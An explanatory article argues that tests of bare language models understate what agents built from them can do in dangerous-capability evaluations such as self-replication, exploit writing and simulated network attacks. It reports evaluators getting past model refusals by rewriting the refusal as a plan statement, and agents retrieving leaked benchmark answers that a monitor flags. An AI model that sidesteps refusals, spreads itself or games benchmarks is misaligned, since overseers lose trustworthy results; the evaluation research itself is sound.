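# Why tests of bare AI models understate the risk of the agents built from them

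## What a bare-model test measures and what turns a model into an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Before releasing a new model, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually have their staff and outside experts test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or copying itself to new machines without human help. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to add.

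People now often use these models through software that lets a model search the web, run programs and keep working on one job for hours. A model together with such software and tools is an *agent*. The same model often achieves more as an agent than when it answers a question once. It may achieve still more, without being retrained, when someone improves the software or pays for more computation. A test score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. Developers test some set-ups before release, but customers, researchers and criminals keep building others afterwards.

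### How a test feeds into a release decision

A capability test needs a set of tasks, a success rate on those tasks, and a threshold, the level at which the developer treats the model as dangerous. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the process. Evaluators first identify how the model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by withholding the model or halting its training until the risk is addressed.

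OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for its GPT-4o model, contains a typical case. OpenAI tested whether the model could act on its own to copy itself or acquire resources. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a rented cloud account and doing simple software engineering for fraud. In 100 trials with suitable tools, GPT-4o completed some of the substeps but none of the tasks, and OpenAI concluded that it could not robustly take autonomous actions.

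If the trials were independent and alike, a true success rate above about 3% would produce no successes in 100 trials less than one time in twenty, so the true rate was probably low. But that bound applies only to GPT-4o with those tools, those prompts and that much computation. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound, but they wouldn't show how often a better-equipped version would succeed.

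A score also depends on how the test defines success. GPT-4o scored 95% on coding questions from OpenAI job interviews, where a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. It scored 19% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, with one attempt at each.

Developers who release a model because of a low score assume that if evaluators cannot make it do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend this assumption. It holds only if success at the proxy tasks is necessary for causing the real harm, and if evaluators have drawn out what the model can do. Researchers call this drawing out *elicitation*, and it involves prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budgets and light further training. Poor elicitation produces false negatives, in which a capable model looks incapable.

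Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse by people. Evaluators can give themselves access that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, and so draw out more of the model's capabilities than a malicious user could. They see no such point of comparison for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, since evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit without knowing where it is.

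Some elicitation is quite crude. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents they had built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The models sometimes refused a task, so the human overseers changed the refusal into a statement that the model would make a plan, then let it continue from there. This was usually enough to get past the refusal. The team wanted to measure what the agents could do, not how likely they were to do it (their *propensity*).

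### The agent loop

A bare model receives a prompt and returns an answer. Announcing *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the only thing language models can do out of the box is "emit text". The text may contain a perfectly good command, but nothing happens until some other program runs it. That other program is the *scaffold*, which many authors call the *harness*. Kinniment and colleagues set out the usual cycle:

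1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the available actions.
2. The model returns text. It may first reason in writing about what to do, and it then names an action.
3. The scaffold parses the text, which means that it picks out the action, and executes it by running a command, loading a web page or starting a helper agent.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
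5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or a stopping rule ends the attempt, for instance because the agent is stuck repeating itself.

In this basic design the model keeps no memory between calls, so at step 30 its only record of the earlier steps is what the scaffold has put in the prompt. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped its earliest actions once the history grew too long for the model to take in, so it could lose an early discovery halfway through a task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the contents of the prompt, the handling of errors, the summarising of old material and the decision to stop as the harness's part in the score.

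Feedback separates an agent from a single model call. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an agent by a closed loop in which the results of earlier actions shape later ones. A script that makes ten model calls in a fixed order, whatever the model returns, is not an agent under this definition.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the simplest well-known version of the loop, ReAct, which is short for reasoning and acting. At each step, the model's context contains all actions and observations so far. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from a set *A* of things it can do in its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and can affect the next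 step. For answering factual questions, *A* held three actions: searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a string on that page, and finishing with an answer.

Yao and colleagues also compared the same frozen model answering at once and answering through the loop, a comparison that later work often skips. With the loop, the model scored slightly lower on one set of questions (27.4% against 28.7%) and somewhat higher on another (60.9% against 57.1%). The team had deliberately made the search tool weak, and in a sample of failures on the first set, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. So a loop does not help automatically, and its value depends on the information it returns to the model.

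ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, though researchers dispute why. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the prompt's worked examples resemble the task, and finds little benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. This is a good reason to doubt that the prompt format helps with planning in general. The other half of the design, in which the scaffold runs a command and returns the result, does not depend on that format.

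### One bug, with and without tools

Suppose a customer complains that a shop's invoicing program, which has forty files of code, makes her total too low when she orders several items with a discount code. Someone repairs the program, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, use this kind of scoring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how a test suite runs the model's code.

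The bare model gets the complaint and perhaps one or two files that the tester thinks are relevant. It must write the whole patch in one reply, without opening another file or running anything. It may guess that the program rounds badly or takes the discount off the wrong item. A strong model will often guess well if the tester included the faulty function. Otherwise it has to patch code it has never read, and a wrong file name is enough to make the patch fail.

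The agent starts from the same complaint, but it also has the files and a command line. It searches for the word "discount" and finds two functions. It then runs the program on an order of three items at £10 each with a 10% code. The total should be £27.00, but the program prints £21.87. This equals 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which shows that the program takes 10% off the whole order once for every item. The agent moves one line and runs the shop's tests. One of them now fails because the refund code relied on the old calculation. The agent corrects that too, runs the tests again and submits the patch.

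The model is the same in both cases, but the agent has more *affordances*, meaning resources and opportunities for affecting the world. In this example they are the files, the command line and the shop's tests. Other agents might have internet access, a password or a bank account. If the first edit is wrong, the bare model fails the task, while the agent needs only a few more steps. The example somewhat favors agents, because a program can check whether a software fault is fixed. An agent drafting a legal argument has no comparable way to find out that its first draft was wrong.

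### Four test conditions

Between the bare model and a well-equipped agent there are many possible set-ups. Four of them cover most of the evidence.

| Condition | What the model works with | What happens with the invoicing bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single answer | One prompt, one reply, no tools | The model writes a patch from the complaint and any code in the prompt |
| 2. Minimal loop | A plain scaffold with basic tools, such as a command line | The agent searches, edits and tests with ordinary commands |
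| 3. Tuned scaffold | A scaffold that its makers have adapted to the task or the model | The agent also has, say, a code-search tool and an instruction to reproduce the fault before editing |
| 4. Tuned scaffold, large budget | The same scaffold with far more computation per attempt | The agent can write several patches, test them all and submit the best |

Some agents fall between the table's categories. Kinniment and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent little beyond a command line, which is clearly a minimal loop. They let another hand subtasks to helper agents, each with a fresh context, which brings it closer to a tuned scaffold. An evaluator can also give a minimal loop a very large budget, a combination that is not in the table.

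Much of the published evidence compares conditions 2, 3 and 4 with one another and omits condition 1. Zhang and colleagues collect cases in which an unchanged model gained or lost many points on a benchmark, but their cases compare one harness with another. Epoch AI recommends a standard minimal scaffold for comparing models, and a leading commercial product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Neither purpose requires a run without tools, which is why condition 1 is often missing. These results are good evidence that testing a poorly equipped agent understates what a well-equipped one can do, but they don't show how far a single answer would fall below both.

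People often call a test "bare" if the model had poorer equipment than it later got, which adds to the confusion. Strictly, the word fits only condition 1. OpenAI's autonomy test of GPT-4o was not bare, since the model had tools. Its 0% result is in doubt because those tools may not have been the best available.

### Token budgets and time horizons

Models read and write text in tokens, which are word fragments. The *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens that an agent may use on one attempt, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Budgets run out faster than one might expect, because a simple scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then over *n* steps the model reads

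*np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If the first prompt is 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a model that rereads the history at each step reads 1,325,000 tokens over 50 steps, although the history is only about 52,000 tokens long at the end. Over 100 steps it reads 5,150,000, nearly four times as many. Scaffolds that summarise or drop old material use fewer tokens but may lose something the model needs. A tight token budget can cut off an attempt that was going well, which the evaluator then records as a failure.

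A *time horizon* measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Evaluators time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. If an agent completes half of the repairs that take a programmer two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours, though the agent itself may need five minutes or a day. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because the agent reaches that success rate only on easier work. A time horizon applies to a model with a particular scaffold and budget, so changing either can change the horizon.

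### GPT-4 in March 2023

The first prominent test of this kind was already an agent test. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC placed the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC found it ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further). The final version had improvements, including a longer context, that were relevant to some of the weaknesses ARC had seen. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement.

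OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, before that work was done. Nine days later it began giving a small group of ChatGPT users a web browser, a code interpreter and plugins from other companies. On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue any goal a user typed in. ARC's evaluation team reports in *Managing risks of our own work* that Richards said he was inspired by OpenAI's description of the team's tests. The team thought someone would probably have built such a program soon anyway.

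Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, and its performance gives no reason to think ARC's finding was wrong. ARC had anticipated the design, which a question-and-answer test would have missed. When the same team published its fuller study later that year, its four agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. One agent, told to obtain a student's password with a fraudulent email, researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues still declined to treat the results as an upper bound on the risk from the underlying models, because other people could fine-tune the models, write better scaffolds or build tools to suit them.

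## How tools let a model finish tasks it could only describe

A bare model that reads the complaint about the invoicing program can usually explain how to find the fault. It will suggest running an order with several items, working out the total by hand and looking for the function that applies the discount, but it can't do any of this itself. A command line lets the model carry out these steps, even though it knows no more about discounts than before.

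### What a tool adds

Most obviously, tools let a model act. A bare model scores zero on some tasks, such as moving a file to another computer, however well it knows the steps.

Tools can also return the result of each action to the model, as they did when the agent ran the faulty invoicing program, so the model no longer has to predict it.

Tools such as search engines and file browsers can also often supply knowledge that a model lacks. Guo and colleagues point out that a better prompt can clarify a request but cannot supply missing knowledge. A code interpreter similarly helps with calculations, because the model can run a three-line script instead of producing the digits of a long sum from memory.

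Finally, the model can check its work, as the agent did by running the shop's tests after its repair.

### Why checking matters most

A check turns a wrong guess from a failed attempt into a short delay, and this advantage grows with the length of the task.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p* on any single try. Suppose also that a check catches a wrong step with probability *d*, and that the model then tries that step once more. The chance of finishing the whole task is

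[*p* + *dp*(1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, a model with no check (*d* = 0) finishes 12% of the time. A check that catches half of the errors raises this to 32%, and one that catches all of them raises it to 82%. The model's accuracy on a single try is the same in all three cases. On a task with only one step, the perfect check would raise success from 90% to 99%, so a test of short questions would hardly reveal its value.

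The calculation makes two assumptions that favor agents. It treats the second try as independent of the first, although a model that has misunderstood a problem will often make the same mistake again. It also assumes that the agent can undo a wrong step, which is true of an edit to a file but not of an email sent to the wrong person.

### Repairing software: SWE-agent

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 faults from SWE-bench. Without interaction, the model wrote a patch in one reply, using the files that a retrieval program had picked as most relevant to the fault report. It repaired 2.67% of the faults this way, 11.00% with a plain Linux shell, and 18.00% with tools the team had designed for it. On all 2,294 faults in SWE-bench, it repaired 1.31% without interaction and 12.47% with the team's tools.

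The interface was fairly simple, with short commands for finding and opening files, a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, and an edit command that rejected edits with syntax errors. Guo and colleagues credit this work with being the first to show empirically that redesigning an agent's interface can substantially raise its score without changing the model.

The rise from 8 repairs to 33 comes closest to measuring the effect of tool access alone, but other things changed along with the tools. The shell agent's prompt included a worked demonstration, and without it the agent made only 22 repairs. The agent also used far more computation, which may explain part of the gain. A successful repair cost $1.46 on average, compared with $0.13 for the single answer. Extra computation is less likely to explain the further rise to 54 repairs, since the average cost per repair rose only to $1.67.

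The agent's behaviour fits the argument about checking. In successful runs it usually began by reproducing the fault or finding it in the code, and from the fifth turn on it mostly edited the code and ran it again. There is less direct evidence. When Yang and colleagues removed the syntax checker, the score fell from 18.0% to 15.0%, a loss of nine repairs. When they removed the edit command altogether, it fell to 10.3%. However, an agent without the syntax checker can still run the program, so removing the syntax checker took away only one small check. The team did not test an agent that had its other tools but no way to check its work. The claim that checking matters most is therefore based more on the arithmetic than on measurement.

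The best systems have since become much better at SWE-bench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a score of 96.0% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. This is not directly comparable with the 18% of 2024, which was on a different subset, SWE-bench Lite. But a score this high leaves very little room for any tool to show an improvement. Anthropic also reports 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version with larger repairs and less leakage of published solutions.

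### Finding security flaws: Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a suite of security tests from Meta, included small programs with memory faults for a model to find and exploit. The test gave the model the whole source file and required a single string in reply, but did not let it run the program or write out any reasoning. The models did badly under these conditions, and Meta's paper concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state.

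Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard. In Project Naptime they gave models some of the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and a way to submit a result for automatic verification. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also ran the original prompt up to 20 times per task to see how far a model could get by guessing repeatedly.

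These were the average scores on the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A score of 1.00 means the model passed every test.

| Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Tools, 1 attempt | Tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
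| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had published a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. With tools, the same model scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 within ten attempts. Repeated guessing does not explain the improvement, since twenty attempts without tools raised the score only to 0.20. Even 0.20 overstates what the model could do without tools, because every success was a partial solution that earned half marks for a string of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected such guessing to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

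Counting the best of several attempts is unlikely to exaggerate the agent's ability here, because its own verifier can detect whether an exploit worked, and someone attacking a real program can often see this too. The count can exaggerate an ability when nobody could tell in practice which attempt had succeeded.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of tools, because Naptime also let the models reason in writing and the wording of the prompt affected scores. The original prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26 would have attributed the low score to a weak model rather than an unclear prompt.

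In a harder group of tests, the model had to make a program crash through a memory error. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16, and it scored 0.76 with tools and twenty attempts, but tools account for only part of that gain. Glazunov and Brand had also compiled the programs with a detector that makes memory errors easier to reproduce, and the detector alone raised the score without tools to 0.32. They then found that some of the programs had a much easier crash that the test's designers had not intended. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 without tools and 0.32 with them on a single attempt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with tools, at 0.22 against 0.27. The advantage of tools was clearer over twenty attempts, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with them and 0.32 without.

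Glazunov and Brand thought that such agents still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a fault, and the agent always had the information it needed to feed input to the program, whereas researchers spend much of their effort finding the right place to look.

Developers have since moved on to harder tests. Anthropic chose five security benchmarks for Claude Opus 5, and CyberSecEval 2 was not among them. OpenAI's current flagship model already scores 100% on one of the five, ExploitBench, according to the company's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

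### Simulated network attacks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger effect on a longer kind of task. Companies sometimes hire security experts to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, which may involve passing through several computers before reaching anything valuable. The researchers built 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each, and counted an attack as successful if the agent reached at least one key machine or set of data.

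Claude Sonnet 4 with a plain shell and a prompt written with an expert's help succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. The researchers examined ten networks to find out why shell agents failed. Depending on the model, the agents carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks. They spent effort on irrelevant work, issued incorrect commands, and filled their prompts with old output.

Singer and colleagues then added an *abstraction layer*, which is software that hides detailed commands behind a small set of high-level tasks. The model chooses the next task, such as surveying part of the network, and specialised programs carry it out. Other programs keep track of what the agent has found. With this layer, the same model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, also succeeded in most of the networks, and the researchers concluded that the layer mattered more than model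 size.

The layer's programmers deserve some of the credit for the 37 successes, because the layer contains a good deal of human expertise and the networks had only known vulnerabilities. But ready-made actions were not enough without a good planner. An established attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model also largely failed on the ten networks, though its actions differed from the layer's.

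Who can get the software matters more for judging risk than who deserves the credit, and Singer and colleagues have published theirs. An evaluator who tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a shell would have recorded a failure rate of over 90% on these networks, but anyone who then added the published software would have had an agent with a success rate of over 90%, without changing the model.

### Exam questions in 2026

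Tools help much less when the task is to answer a question. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, designed to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search. Developers often test a model on it both with and without tools.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page retrieval and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces the results from Anthropic's system card. The benchmark site AI Stats lists the same score with tools. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, from 42.7% without tools to 60.0% with them. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which reproduces these scores, notes that DeepSeek does not describe the tools.

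The two models are 14.1 percentage points apart without tools and only 4.7 apart with them. The developers ran their own tests with their own tools, so this is weak evidence, but a smaller gap is plausible because a model that knows less has more to gain from looking things up. In Project Naptime, by contrast, the weaker models gained least, but they struggled to chain several tool calls together at all. A model may need a certain level of skill before tools help it much, and recent models are well past the level of GPT-3.5.

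Neither pair completely isolates the effect of tools. In the run with tools, Claude Mythos Preview could work through as many as 3 million tokens per question, with a summary of its progress every 50,000. Some of its extra 7.9 points may therefore come from working longer.

Tools add almost nothing on some mathematics. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 49 problems drawn from recent research papers, with four runs per problem. It scored 90.8% without tools (178 of 196 answers correct) and 91.3% with them (179 of 196). Human experts also gave full marks to the same model's solutions to all six problems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it produced without tools or a harness.

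A bare model can complete an exam question or a written proof because the answer is text, so a test without tools does not always understate what a model can do. Such tests understate ability most when the model must change something outside its reply and can learn the details only as it works, as in repairing a large program or moving through an unfamiliar network. Many of the dangerous abilities that developers test for, such as breaking into networks or copying a model to new machines, involve tasks of this kind.

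### When tools get in the way

Tool calls often fail, and agents don't always recover. Yang and colleagues' agent made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs on the full SWE-bench. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after a single failure. If the chance of recovering from a wrong step in the earlier calculation is also 57.2%, a perfect check raises success on the 20-step task to about 42% instead of 82%. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the faults the agent failed to repair, according to a language model's count that the researchers spot-checked.

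A badly designed tool can be worse than none. One version of the SWE-agent interface had a search command that showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does. The agent tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its context. It repaired 12.0% of the faults with this command and 15.7% with no special search command. Its score also fell, from 18.0% to 12.7%, when the file viewer displayed whole files instead of 100 lines.

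Too many tools can also make an agent less successful. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and reported that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% with the same model. This is a company's account of its own work, so it deserves less weight than the controlled experiments, but it suggests that an evaluator who gives a model every available tool may not get its best performance.

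### Answers on the web

Web access can also inflate a benchmark score. Epoch AI warns that an agent with a search tool may find the benchmark's original dataset, or a site that has copied some of its problems. Evaluators can block these sites, but new copies keep appearing, so the blocklist has to be kept up to date.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions. Another Claude model then reads every transcript and flags any run that seems to have retrieved an answer from such a source, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. This can slightly understate a model's ability, since it also loses the mark on problems it would have solved anyway.

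The known errors are small. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more cases of cheating. That correction covers only the cases the new method caught and the old one missed, so it does not measure how much an evaluator without a blocklist or review would overstate the score.

Whether to count an answer the agent finds online depends on the purpose of the test. Humanity's Last Exam uses hard questions as a proxy for expertise, and an answer copied from a page about the exam isn't evidence of how the model would do on unpublished questions. But someone who wants an agent to do harm has no reason to care where it finds the method. If the agent can find and use a working method on the open web, an evaluator who blocks the page will understate what that person could achieve.

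## How the control program around a model changes its score

Two agents with the same model and tools can get very different results, because the scaffold controls what the model reads at each step. Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program finds out at step 12 that the refund code relies on the old discount calculation. If the scaffold has deleted the message showing this by step 40, the agent may well submit a patch that breaks refunds.

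Several research teams have tried to change only the scaffold while keeping the model and tools fixed. Few fully succeeded, and the teams' results range from no detectable difference to scores several times higher.

### The parts of a scaffold

When the history grows too long for the model, a scaffold can delete the oldest messages (*truncation*) or replace them with a summary (*compaction*). Some scaffolds also let the model write notes that stay in the prompt when the scaffold deletes or summarizes the rest of the history.

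Many scaffolds ask the model for a written plan. In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both agents prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. A list helps the model remember what is left to do, but it can keep the model working on a bad approach. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of trying something else.

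Other scaffolds divide the work among sub-agents. In Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several sub-agents propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code uses sub-agents more sparingly, when the main agent calls them to help search the code or plan.

A scaffold may also retry failed tool calls, tell the model to check its work, and end the attempt after a set time or number of turns. These rules affect how an agent fails as well as how often. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, with 100 trials per scaffold. Agents in OpenHands-SDK submitted a plausible but wrong solution 14 times and ran out of turns 12 times. Agents in Goose and OpenCode failed about as often overall, but never by submitting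 a plausible wrong solution.

### Catching errors on long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Over 30 steps, it succeeds 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If the scaffold helps the model catch and correct half of its mistakes, each step is effectively 97.5% reliable, and the success rate rises to 47%. A new model that made half as many mistakes would produce the same improvement, so an evaluator can't tell from the final score whether the model or the scaffold changed.

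In practice, many failed tool calls set the agent back only a step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for particular behaviours. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run contained a failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded. Agents that fixed a failed call or a missed instruction midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as agents that didn't. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some may arise because work on easy tasks is easier to correct and check.

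An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. They gave three models 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified under three harnesses, all with a 50-step limit. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or compression of old material. The second added compression, simpler tool descriptions and structured retries. The full harness also had the model check itself at every step, checked for repeated actions, and could return the agent to an earlier state.

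Across the three harnesses, GLM-5.1 scored 52.5%, 56.5% and 65.5%; GPT-5.4 scored 55.0%, 58.5% and 63.5%; and Kimi K2.6 scored 52.0%, 59.0% and 60.5%. Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while the gap between the best and worst models within any one harness was only 2.5 to 5 points.

The second comparison means less than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were already close together on a coding leaderboard. They also made the minimal harness deliberately poor. But scores moved in the same direction for all three models, which fits the arithmetic. The experiment can't show which part of a harness changed the score most, because each harness added several parts at once. With only 100 tasks, the smaller changes in score could also be due to chance.

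### Lost memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules as it plays. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

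OpenAI changed the control program to keep the model's reasoning and to use compaction instead of truncation. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it doesn't give a separate score for each change.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since found a similar effect in a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

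Those two scores are the best for each harness and come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At the low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize tested Astra with a code sandbox in a separate harness, so a code tool doesn't explain the gap between these two harnesses.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models through the same plain interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, mixed the two up by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement, but the rest of the gap in the headline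 comparison came from the scaffold.

### Five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and gave each agent three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back. In the last, the model wrote a plan without using any tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. These were the success rates at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault had interrupted:

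| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the largest gap of any model, 28 points, but that figure depends heavily on how one treats interrupted runs. An unexpected error code from Anthropic's service spoiled 314 Claude runs, all in the two scaffolds with planners. The 28-point figure assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone as well as the rest. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. If every interrupted run of the better scaffold had succeeded, the gap would have been 31. The error arose when agents fetched web pages, so the affected questions may have been harder than average, and the true gap is probably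 somewhat smaller than 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agents had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and they lacked a text editor. Only the two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, and the scores of Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 differed by less than 5 points between them. Most of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than the loop. But Gemini scored 11 points higher when it planned first, and Haiku scored 26 points lower, so the scaffold mattered a great deal for some models even with the same tools.

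Starace had planned to run the models with their reasoning modes on, but turned the modes off because of the cost. This probably made the planners' effect larger, since a model that reasons at length before acting can do some of the planning itself. Starace also expected planning first to help with questions that involve reading files, but the results did not support this.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

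Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) because evaluators rarely ran different models in the same scaffold or the same model in different scaffolds. Their first release covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds designed for a benchmark usually scored higher than HAL's general-purpose scaffold. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published computational research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

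Some of these gaps are very large. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which GPT-5 repaired 46% of software faults with the SWE-agent scaffold but only 12% with a general scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general scaffold. Differences this large suggest that the general scaffold was bad at repairing software.

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores, and adding the scaffold to the calculation improved the fit more than adding the model did.

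This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the scaffolds in the data ran on only one benchmark, which makes a good scaffold hard to distinguish from an easy set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for this by accounting for the benchmark first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a larger set of HAL data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are still missing, so the effects can be only partly separated. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis.

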